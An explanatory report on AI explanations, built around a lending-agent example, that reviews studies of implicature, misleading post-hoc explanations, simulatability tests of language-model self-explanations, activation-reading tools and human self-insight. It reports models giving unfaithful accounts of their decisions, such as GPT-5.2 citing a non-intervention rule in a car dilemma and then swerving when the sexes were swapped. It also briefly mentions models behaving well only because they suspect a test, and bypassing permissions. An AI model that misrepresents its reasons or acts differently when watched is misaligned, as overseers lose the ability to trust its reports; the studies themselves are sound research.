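A listener can make a similar mistake when the speaker is too specific. A pigeon that has learned to peck at any red target pecks at a scarlet one. Alice's explanation, "Because it's scarlet", is true, but a listener who expects her to choose her words carefully will conclude that the pigeon ignores crimson. Harding and colleagues note that this kind of inference is weaker when the alternative is hard to say. If the pigeon pecked at scarlet and blue targets, Alice might say "scarlet" because English has no single word for "scarlet or blue". Likewise, an applicant who knows that the bank's form has room for only one reason should conclude little from the absence of others.

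The lending agent prints the same line whatever the reader is trying to decide. If the approved applicant is deciding whether to leave her job before she applies for another loan, the line is good advice. But if her neighbour, who has a past default, saw the line and paid a fee to apply, its goodness for him would be negative.

### Is usefulness a merit in an explanation?

Many philosophers would object that this account describes communication rather than explanation. Michael Strevens wrote in 2008 that anyone who wants to know what explanation is must learn to "see past the communicative conventions" of scientists to the explanatory facts. He compared those conventions to the atmospheric distortion that an astronomer studies to see the stars more clearly. On this view, the drought explains the fire equally well regardless of whether Bob has a thatched roof or what he does with the information.

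Harding and colleagues reply that their account keeps causation in the meaning of "because". A statement must cite a cause to count as an explanation, however useful it is, and usefulness only ranks the statements that do. They argue that usefulness alone accounts for several preferences that other theories treat as separate rules. People prefer explanations that cite causes they did not know about, that hold under many background conditions, and that are neither too specific nor too general. They accept that the best explanation for a listener with unusual beliefs or aims may have few of these features.

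They answer the charge that anything useful would count as an explanation. But goodness compares only payoffs, so a false statement can score well. For example, the bank could save the neighbour the fee by telling him, falsely, that it never lends to people with a past default. Goodness seems best as a second test, for explanations already known to be true. It is also hard to apply to a printed line with thousands of readers, because each faces a different decision.

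### Do people notice that something is missing?

A listener who senses that an explanation is incomplete can ask for more. In *How people detect incomplete explanations*, Korman and Khemlani propose that people find an explanation complete when they can picture everything in it as one sequence of events. They tested this with invented subjects, such as a factory device called a Zindo. Participants imagined they were teachers and rated their students' explanations of an event C from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). The table gives the average ratings from the two experiments, with 51 and 50 participants.

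| Explanation | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A causes B, and B causes C | 3.56 | 3.26 |
| A causes C, and B causes C | 3.02 | 2.83 |
| A causes B, and A causes C | 2.84 | 2.64 |
| A causes C | 2.71 | not included |

The low rating for a single cause is somewhat reassuring, since "because you have a steady income" gives only one cause. It was also surprising, because one cause and one effect form a single sequence, and according to the theory people should find that complete. Korman and Khemlani suggest that people also want to hear what led to the cause.

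The other ratings are less reassuring. The bank could expand its explanation into a causal chain: "Your permanent job gives you a steady income, and your steady income led to the approval." If the pattern in these ratings carries over to loans, applicants would find this more complete, though it adds no information about whom the agent approves. A statement of the agent's entire policy would describe two separate routes to approval, which people tend to find less complete than a chain. However, the differences are only about half a point on a five-point scale, and the participants rated explanations without having to use them.

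People seem to notice a gap within a sequence. *Explanatory Completeness* describes three experiments in which participants chose questions to ask about chains of events and could detect where a chain was broken. *New theory on explanatory completeness* reports four later experiments, in which people preferred connected chains to explanations with a missing link, such as "A causes X and B causes C". But leaving out the lending agent's second route creates no gap of this kind, since "you have an income and no past default, so we approved you" is a connected chain even without mentioning guarantors.

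In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) studied how well people understand a system after reading incomplete explanations of it. They distinguished *soundness* ("nothing but the truth") from *completeness* ("the whole truth"). Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight songs that a program recommended to them. The program chose artists by finding listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees.

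Each participant received one of four types of explanation, on paper. The most sound explanations described the actual decision trees, while the least sound replaced them with a single test on one feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations also included a flow chart of the whole process, the program's confidence in each song and all fifteen similar listeners. The least complete left out the chart and the confidence and showed only five listeners. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the program had recommended it.

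The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10. Three of the four highest scores came from people who received explanations that were both sound and complete. People who received sound but incomplete explanations, the closest match to a true one-line reason, had some of the lowest scores. Participants with the most complete explanations mentioned more features that the program really used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't use (4.6 against 6.3). People who received complete but unsound explanations understood the choice of artists best, but the three people who trusted their explanations least were also in this group. One of those three could not understand why the program kept using loudness.

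Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive, not conclusive. The complete explanations also differed from the others in several ways, so it is unclear which addition helped. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that true statements are enough for people to understand a system.

### Explainers who want a particular outcome

Grice's listener assumes that the speaker is trying to help. Harding and colleagues build the same assumption into their model, in which Alice has no aims of her own. But a bank that has refused a loan may want the applicant to accept the decision, while she may want to challenge it. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call such a situation *adversarial* in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. They contrast it with cooperative situations, such as engineers looking for faults in their own model.

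An explainer with something to gain can mislead without lying if it has several true explanations to choose from. In the earlier example, the agent refused the woman with an income and a guarantor because she had both existing debt and a past default. The bank can truthfully give her either reason. If it tells her "because you have existing debt", she may pay it off and come back. She may give up if it mentions only the past default, which she cannot change. If an agent refused someone only because of a low income combined with a particular postcode, the bank could mention only the income.

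With a real model, the bank has far more explanations to choose from. Using a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for every individual in a standard set of German credit records, which has twenty facts about each person. The bank can also choose between explanation methods, and several popular ones identified different facts as most important to the same prediction. It can even choose which people a method compares the applicant with. In one constructed example, changing this comparison group shifted almost all of the weight from one fact to another.

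A bank could also pick the model whose explanations it preferred, and an outsider would find it hard to object if the models were equally accurate. On a set of medical records, two models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their explanations could differ considerably even when the predictions matched. On the credit records, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.

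Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations computed after the decision are at best of very limited use in adversarial situations. An examiner who can query the agent should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly, but a refused applicant usually can't query the agent. The paper shows how much room the bank has to choose, but it doesn't measure how often banks take advantage of it.

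An applicant who suspects that the bank is choosing its reasons to suit itself should rely only on the literal meaning of what it tells her. If the bank says "because you have a past default", and she trusts it not to lie outright, she can conclude that the default was a cause, but not that it was the only cause or the most important one, or that there is nothing she can do.

### Adding words that cancel the inference

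People can cancel a conversational implicature without contradicting themselves. For example, someone can say "Some of the forms have arrived, in fact all of them" or "You needed a steady income, but we approve some people without one". In the table, the reader takes each statement as the whole rule unless its wording excludes that reading.

| What the bank prints for the applicant | Cases the reader gets wrong | Cases the reader knows are open |
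|---|---|---|
| "Because you have a steady income" | 5 | 0 |
| "Because you have a steady income and no past default" | 3 | 0 |
| "You needed a steady income, but it isn't always enough, and we approve some people without one" | 0 | 14 |
| "A steady income and no past default are always enough, but we approve some people in other ways" | 0 | 12 |
| The whole rule, ending with "and nobody else" | 0 | 0 |

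The third and fourth statements leave the reader with questions she knows she can't answer, instead of wrong predictions. The fourth is better because it also states its scope. If the rule is too long to print, something like the fourth statement is probably the best short line. It makes clear that other routes exist, so people who don't fit the stated reason have grounds to ask before giving up.

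Extra information helps only if people take it in. In the music study, every participant had a sheet listing all the song features that the program used. Yet each of them assumed at some point that it used something else, such as the singer's tone of voice. One woman had read the sheet several times before she asked whether the program took lyrics into account. Participants also rated how often the explanations included every important detail, on a scale from 0 (never) to 21 (always). The average was 13 overall and 18 among those who received the soundest and most complete explanations.

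A standard phrase such as "other factors may apply" would also cancel the false inference, but if the bank prints it on every letter, nobody learns which factors apply or whether they could help. "A guarantor can make up for a past default if you have no debt" is hardly longer and would answer the inspector's question.

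## Testing explanations by whether they help predict the agent

A bank can test how well its printed lines inform readers without a theory of what readers infer from them. It can ask readers what the agent would do with other applicants, then compare their answers with what the agent does. The more often an explanation leads observers to the right prediction, the higher its *simulatability*. The idea is older than today's language models, but researchers now often use it to test these models' explanations of their own answers.

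### The test, step by step

A typical test has five steps:

1. The agent decides a case and explains its decision.
2. The researchers alter the case.
3. An observer who knows the original case and decision, but not the explanation, predicts what the agent will do in the altered case.
4. An observer who also has the explanation makes the same prediction.
5. The researchers run the agent on the altered case to see which predictions were right.

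An observer with no explanation might expect the agent to approve all four people who each differ from the approved applicant in one fact. That is right for the people with debt or a guarantor, but wrong for the people with no income or a past default. An observer who has read "because you have a steady income", and takes income to be the whole rule, also gets the person with no income right. The explanation raises the share of correct predictions from 2/4 to 3/4.

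Unlike sufficiency, the prediction test also picks up what observers read into an explanation, including their mistakes.

### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, were the first to run such a test on explanations that language models write in free-form prose. In their opening example, a model answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly, and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model would also answer "yes" about penguins. If it does, the explanation is a good guide to the model, even though that answer is wrong.

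An explanation can also be accurate about the world but a poor basis for predicting the model's answers. GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. But when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, it answered "no".

Let C\* be the set of altered questions to which an observer can infer the model's answer from the explanation. Chen and colleagues define two scores:

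precision = the share of questions in C\* for which the observer's inference matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two questions in C\*

"Humans do not consume meat" has higher generality than "Muslims do not consume pork", because it bears on a more varied set of questions.

In the main test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered yes/no questions that take several steps of factual reasoning. A language model wrote ten altered questions for each explanation. Human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped those with no implied answer. Precision, the share of remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer, was about 80 per cent for both models. Chen and colleagues consider this low, since random guessing would be right half the time. Precision did not correlate with how factually correct and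 coherent people found the explanation. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore do little to make its behaviour easier to predict.

The figure of 80 per cent has no baseline, however. Observers might have predicted many of those answers without reading any explanation.

### Counting only what the explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much the explanation improves on a prediction made without it. Their score is the *normalized simulatability gain*:

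gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

A gain of 1 means that the explanation makes every prediction right, 0 means that it doesn't help, and a negative gain means that observers do better without it. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.50 per cent of the time without its explanations and 82.05 per cent of the time with them. The gain is

(0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) = 0.0955 / 0.2750 ≈ 0.347.

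On balance, then, the explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

The study covers 18 models from five families, all current in January 2026. The models answered seven sets of questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whom a self-driving car should spare. Each set contained 1,000 pairs of cases, one original and one altered, for a total of 7,000 pairs. In six of the sets, both cases came from an existing dataset and differed in at most two facts. Five language models, none among the strongest available, served as observers.

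Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows five of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations after which all five observers predicted wrongly.

| Model | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Normalized gain | Every observer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
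| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

The smallest models had low gains, but beyond a modest size, bigger models were not consistently better. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest gain. The subject mattered more than model size. Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8 per cent on diabetes diagnoses but only 6.0 per cent on the self-driving dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4 per cent.

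Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well an ideal observer would do if it always knew the model's most common answer. For Qwen 3 32B, this observer would reach a gain of 77.8 per cent, compared with 35.6 per cent for real observers. Randomness therefore accounts for only about a third of the real observers' shortfall from 100 per cent.

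### A principle that did not survive a swap

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This definition is broader than the sense of "misleading" used so far, because it includes cases where the observers would have been wrong without the explanation too. Their clearest example is one of the self-driving dilemmas.

A car's brakes have failed. If it continues ahead, it will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four people inside: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. If it swerves, it will kill four pedestrians crossing on a red signal: two female doctors, a female executive and another woman. GPT-5.2 chose to continue ahead. It explained that staying on course "is generally preferred over swerving", and that a car should not deliberately steer into pedestrians.

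The researchers then swapped the sexes, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Nothing else changed, and the explanation applied just as well to the new case, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5, which had made a similar appeal to not intervening, did the same.

Both of GPT-5.2's choices spared the women, although its explanation does not mention sex. The two questions differed only in who was male and who was female, which suggests that sex decided the choices, even if the stated principle is a default that other considerations can override. This isn't proof, because GPT-5.2 answered each question only once and might have answered differently on another run. Repeating both questions many times would show whether the pattern holds.

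The wider results give only limited support for the idea that models hide their biases behind respectable reasons. In the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age was no more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation. In the breast cancer questions, the fact most strongly linked to highly misleading explanations was whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Such explanations were 1.83 times as common when that fact changed as when it stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts that matter to the task.

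Still, some individual explanations look bad. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married and worked as a manager earned more than $50,000. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and mentioned neither race nor marital status. When the researchers changed her description to Black and divorced, it predicted that she did not earn more than $50,000. Since both facts changed at once, the test can't show which of them mattered.

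### Explanations borrowed from another model

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, regardless of who wrote it. Observers without an explanation tended to predict too many changes in the model's answer. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a new answer in 35.4 per cent of the cases in which the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations cut this to 18.2 per cent, but they might have done so just by making the original answer look well supported.

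Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but came from a different family. The models' own explanations gave a higher normalized gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements.

One pair of cases shows how one model's explanation can mislead observers about another model. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee in an entry-level sales job would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her tenure of less than two years, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. In the altered case, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave.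 All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they used that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they used the other model's.

Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the borrowed explanations produced between 88 and 95 per cent of the gain, so observers seem to have learned mostly about the task, such as which facts a reasonable analyst would weigh, and only a little about the particular model.

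Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar result with different material. Three small open models answered a question about a short passage, and GPT-5 mini then predicted how they would answer another question about the same passage. Giving GPT-5 mini the reasoning that Llama 3 wrote before answering raised the share of exactly right predictions about Llama 3 by 24.0 percentage points. When GPT-5 mini used the same reasoning to predict the other two models, the share still rose by 18.2 points on average.

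That study mainly aimed to compare explanations that models write themselves with *verbalized feature attributions*. A separate method produces these attributions by altering parts of the passage to find which parts most influence the answer, then putting the result into words. The table gives the range of improvements across the three models.

| What the observer received | Change in exactly right predictions (percentage points) |
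|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before its answer | +18.4 to +24.0 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| The model's short justification after its answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, which another model rewrote as a fluent sentence | +1.7 to +2.4 |
| The most influential words, listed in a fixed template | −1.1 to +0.6 |

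Quoting one sentence from the passage was far more useful than the model's justification, and making the evidence more fluent seems to have removed most of its value. These results may not carry over to other tasks. Step-by-step reasoning about a passage repeats facts from it, which could help the observer answer the second question for itself. On Mayne and colleagues' questions, the Qwen 3 models' short explanations to users were more useful for predicting their behaviour than their reasoning was, perhaps because the reasoning was more than five times as long.

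### People gain more confidence than accuracy

The observers in these experiments were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

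With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, that is a gain of about 5 per cent. In a study this small, such a slight improvement could easily be chance.

The participants' notes show why some explanations failed. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. From this, a participant wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would judge police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth describe such explanations as persuasive but not diagnostic. Participants did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply directly to the follow-up question.

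In the same study, the explanations helped language models much more, raising accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer model and about 15 for a stronger one. The model's yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time on the questions both answered. That is low agreement for a model standing in for people, so it is unclear how far results such as Mayne and colleagues' apply to human readers. A customer who reads a bank's letter may feel more confident about what the agent will do without being any better at predicting it.

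### Agents that act in an open world

A lending agent makes one decision at a time. An agent that acts over a long period is harder to explain, because each action may serve a distant goal. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for such agents, CRAFTER-XAI-Bench. It uses Crafter, a computer game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and meets monsters. The researchers trained three agents with different rewards. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items, and one avoids attacking monsters.

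The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a question such as why the agent is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. A language model derives five predictions from the explanation being tested. Each prediction pairs a change to the game state with the action the explanation implies the agent would then take. The researchers make each change and run the agent, and the explanation's score is the share of predictions that come true.

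A language model that only put the output of standard explanation tools into words scored 0.14 on this test, although its explanations scored 0.99 for fluency. The best existing approach, a dashboard of the tools' output, scored 0.20. Kim and colleagues' method scored 0.46. It treats a draft explanation as a list of claims and tests the doubtful ones on the agent. If one claim is that the agent makes a stone pickaxe because it plans to gather iron, the method can remove the iron and check whether the agent still makes the pickaxe. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without such experiments brought the score only to 0.18.

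These scores are not comparable with scores on yes/no questions, since the agent can choose among many actions. Even so, more than half of the predictions based on the best explanations were wrong. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat, because the benchmark evaluates explanations with the same kind of experiment that the method uses to write them.

### Whether reading a model's activations helps

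Researchers can also try to explain a language model using its *activations*, the large sets of numbers it computes as it processes text. Several tools translate activations into words. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether such tools help an observer predict behaviour. To get realistic test cases, they built an automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

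CHIVE first runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. It then investigates each behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

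A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain some code that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). Despite the names, the function adds a random whole number below "max" to "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

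The prediction test uses the results of these experiments. An observer receives the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurs, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. True claims are about edits that changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false ones are about edits that changed it by at most 15. Some observers could also use one of three tools:

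- An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A *natural-language autoencoder* describes an activation in a passage of text.
- A *sparse autoencoder* breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the observer rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

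| Observer | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any observer, and two tools clearly hurt Gemini's performance. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a second model, Qwen3-8B, and when they varied how much the observers could use the tools. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

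The tools changed the observers' verdicts on roughly one claim in ten. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as probably generating a number between "min" and "max", which pointed to the right cause. In another case, the autoencoder misled the observer. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The autoencoder's output was about famous streamers, so the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

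The tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked the autoencoder's output for 479 true claims and found the cause stated explicitly for only three. Weaker hints were common but added almost nothing to what the observer could already see in the conversation. The output also made observers more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the autoencoder, Claude's accuracy rose from 74 to 81 per cent on false claims but fell from 73 to 63 per cent on true ones.

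### Why the negative result may not carry over

Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution about this result. Anyone who can run the model can settle these claims without a tool, by editing the prompt. The tools matter most where no clean experiment is possible. For example, a model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test, and it can be very hard to build a scenario realistic enough to avoid suspicion. The behaviours in the study were also mostly simple and had causes in the prompt itself, which favours an observer who just reads the conversation.

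In earlier studies, similar tools did help investigators find quirks that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a quirk tends to show up in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the conversation, so no concept looks out of place. All three tools were also limited to reading activations. The test excluded methods that alter them because altering the model comes close to running the experiment that the observer is supposed to predict. The activations may therefore contain the causal link, and better tools might find it.

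*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the researchers' summary of their study, adds that developers often use the tools to support claims about what a model believed rather than what it would have done. But claims about belief usually imply something about behaviour. "The model thought it was allowed to bypass the permissions" is reassuring only if the model would have left them alone had it thought otherwise. The researchers conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive until experiments confirm them, which seems right. The study doesn't show that the tools are useless for harder questions, but people who use them for those questions now have less reason to assume they work.

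### The score depends on the altered cases

Any score from such a test depends partly on which cases the researchers chose. The table applies Mayne and colleagues' formula to two explanations of the approval in the lending example. It assumes that an observer without an explanation always expects another approval, and that an observer with one treats it as the whole rule.

| Altered cases | Right with no explanation | "A steady income": right (gain) | "A steady income and no past default": right (gain) |
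|---|---|---|---|
| People who differ from her in one fact | 2/4 | 3/4 (0.50) | 4/4 (1.00) |
| People who differ in one or two facts | 5/10 | 7/10 (0.40) | 8/10 (0.60) |
| All fifteen other cases | 6/15 | 10/15 (0.44) | 12/15 (0.67) |
| People with a guarantor | 5/8 | 5/8 (0.00) | 5/8 (0.00) |

The longer explanation scores perfectly on the applicant's nearest neighbours but doesn't help predict decisions about people with a guarantor. Real models show similar effects. When Mayne and colleagues let the altered cases differ from the original in up to five facts, the gain fell steadily as more facts changed. In Hong and Roth's study of 28 people, explanations raised accuracy by 6 percentage points when the follow-up question included extra background facts, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had written the question.

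Choosing the altered cases to fit each explanation makes the test easier for narrow explanations. "We approve people with an income, no past default and no debt" applies to only one person besides the applicant and is right about her, so its precision is 1/1. "We approve people with an income" applies to seven others and is right about four, so its precision is 4/7. The narrow statement scores better because it applies to fewer people and so has fewer chances to be wrong. For this reason, Chen and colleagues report generality alongside precision, and Kim and colleagues advise reading their scores together with a rating of how informative the explanation is. Mayne and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the cases without looking at the explanation, so an explanation that doesn't apply to most of them gets little credit.

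### What observers already know

An observer fills the gaps in an explanation with their own knowledge of the world. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model's explanation is that omnivores can use chopsticks. An observer who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can use them. If the model classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it will answer "no", and the explanation will fail the test even though the model followed it.

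An observer's background knowledge can also make a poor explanation look good. Kim and colleagues point out that language models know many standard datasets well. If the agent is usually right, an observer can predict its answers by working out the correct ones, without relying on the explanation. Subtracting the observer's accuracy without an explanation removes much of this effect, but the score then depends on how good the observer is. In Mayne and colleagues' study, Qwen3-32B had the lowest accuracy without explanations and a normalized gain of about 34 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash had the highest accuracy and a gain of about 23 per cent. The gain therefore depends on the observer and the set of cases as well as the explanation.

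### Predicting a decision and describing how it came about

Mayne and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. In this report, "faithful" means that an explanation reflects how the model actually made the decision. An explanation can help an observer predict the model without being faithful in this second sense.

Suppose that everyone in town with a steady income has a salary account, and that nobody else does. The lending agent uses income and never looks at accounts. If the bank printed "because you have a salary account", readers would predict the agent's decisions just as well as they would from the true explanation about income. No test on real applicants could distinguish the two explanations, so a tester would have to invent an applicant with a salary account and no income.

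Test designers therefore have to choose between using records from existing datasets and editing prompts. Mayne and colleagues prefer existing records because changing one fact at a time can produce absurd cases, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. But such records preserve the correlations that let a false reason pass the test. CHIVE edits prompts, and Karvonen and colleagues discard edits that change more than one thing, which gives better evidence about causes. They still treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not as a description of what happens inside the model.

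A faithful explanation can also fail the test. Chen and colleagues note that a complete list of a model's weights describes its decision process perfectly, but no human could predict anything from it.

A failed prediction is often more informative than a successful one. If GPT-5.2 had been following a rule against swerving, it would have stayed on course after the swap. It chose to swerve, which is strong evidence against that rule. If it had stayed on course, many other rules would have fitted its behaviour equally well.

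## Whether an agent can report its own policy

GPT-5.2 had room to mention sex when it explained why the car should stay on course, so brevity doesn't account for the omission. It may have had no accurate information about what decided its answer. A loan officer who has worked by feel for twenty years might likewise describe her whole policy willingly and get it wrong, and a longer explanation wouldn't help.

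### Fitting a policy to someone's judgments

Psychologists test this with *policy capturing*, which estimates people's policies from their judgments. It grew out of Kenneth Hammond's research on how clinicians use information, according to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. A typical study has four steps:

1. A judge rates many cases, each described by the same facts x₁ to x_k.
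2. The researchers find the weights b₀ to b_k for which the equation *judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_kx_k* best matches the ratings.
3. The judge says how much each fact counted, often by dividing 100 points among them.
4. The researchers compare the stated weights with the fitted ones.

The facts have to vary independently. If nearly everyone with a steady income also had a clean record, an equation that used only income would fit a loan officer's decisions about as well as one that used only the record.

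In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic (1968) applied the method to two young stockbrokers. Broker A named the eleven facts he needed to assess a share, such as dividend yield and the trend in profit margins. Slovic gave each fact two possible values and made up 128 companies, a balanced sample of the 2,048 possible combinations. Both brokers spent about ten hours rating them on a nine-point scale, then divided 100 points among the eleven facts.

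Broker A had recruited Broker B because he thought they chose shares in similar ways, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. Broker A was much better at describing himself, giving weights extremely close to the fitted ones. Broker B's stated weights were less accurate.

However, this result depends on how one measures a fact's importance. One index was how far the average rating moved when the fact changed. A second index squared that movement, so a fact that moved ratings twice as far counted four times as much. By the second index, both brokers described their own weights badly. Slovic preferred the first index partly because he thought experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. That is a reasonable way to choose an index, but it makes the good match on the first index weaker evidence that the brokers had insight.

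Weights also leave out how facts combine. Broker A treated a high dividend yield as a good sign when profit margins were falling and as a bad sign when they were rising. He could explain this when Slovic showed him the graph, but no single weight for dividend yield could express it.

The lending agent shows the same problem more clearly. Over all sixteen cases, each favourable fact raises the approval rate from 2/8 to 5/8, so policy capturing gives all four facts equal weight. A loan officer who followed the agent's rule and reported "25 points each" would get a perfect score for self-insight. Yet two applicants with 50 points each can get different decisions. The agent approves someone whose only favourable facts are an income and a clean record, and refuses someone whose only favourable facts are an income and a guarantor.

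### The case for poor self-insight, and the replies

A 1971 review by Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein suggested that people are usually poor at stating how much weight they give each factor in a decision. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the much broader claim that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices and mainly infer their explanations afterwards. Their paper, *Telling more than we can know*, became one of the most influential in psychology.

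John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus Statistical Importance Weights*, objected that newer studies had not confirmed the view of stated weights that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. They taught people a known policy and then asked for the weights. In their first experiment, nine students guessed the prices of 100 diamonds and saw the correct price after each guess. The computer set the price, apart from some random noise, at

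200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carat + 500.

The students then said how important each feature was. Prices calculated from these statements had a median correlation of 0.70 with the prices the students had given for the last fifty diamonds, compared with 0.80 for prices calculated from the fitted weights. Much of the gap came from three students whose stated weights matched their own pricing poorly. John and Edwards took this and a second experiment as strong evidence that people are aware of their cognitive processes. But a student could have reported what she had learned about diamond prices without knowing anything about how she made her own guesses.

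Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, responded to doubts about self-insight by testing whether judges could recognize their own policies among those captured from various people. They could, so a judge may know her policy better than she can describe it by assigning points to each factor. However, recognition is easier than description, because one unusual weight could be enough to identify a policy.

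*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a later study that used a similar test on the prescribing decisions of 32 British family doctors. The doctors were no better at recognising the policies they had stated themselves than the policies researchers had fitted to their decisions.

If a stated policy doesn't match the fitted one, the error may be in the fit rather than the report. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that self-insight studies recover a policy twice, once with statistics and once by asking the judge, and that either attempt can fail. Suppose a loan officer looks at income first and, if there is none, ignores everything else. A researcher who fits four weights to her decisions and asks her for four weights may wrongly conclude that she doesn't know her own policy, because a weighted equation doesn't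 describe how she decides.

### People know their weights better than their method

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested the older studies' assumption that everyone weighs every feature of the options. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, which differed in nine features. The researchers fitted several models to each participant's choices. One model assumed that the person weighed all nine features, and the others assumed shortcuts, such as choosing by a single feature. Only 40 per cent of participants weighed all nine.

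Participants then reported their weights and method. To test whether outsiders could do as well, the researchers showed other people all of one participant's choices and paid them for accurately reporting that participant's weights and method.

| Choices | Stated and fitted weights, average correlation | Same, for an observer's report | Participants who reported the right method |
|---|---|---|---|
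| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | not tested | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.32 | 47% |

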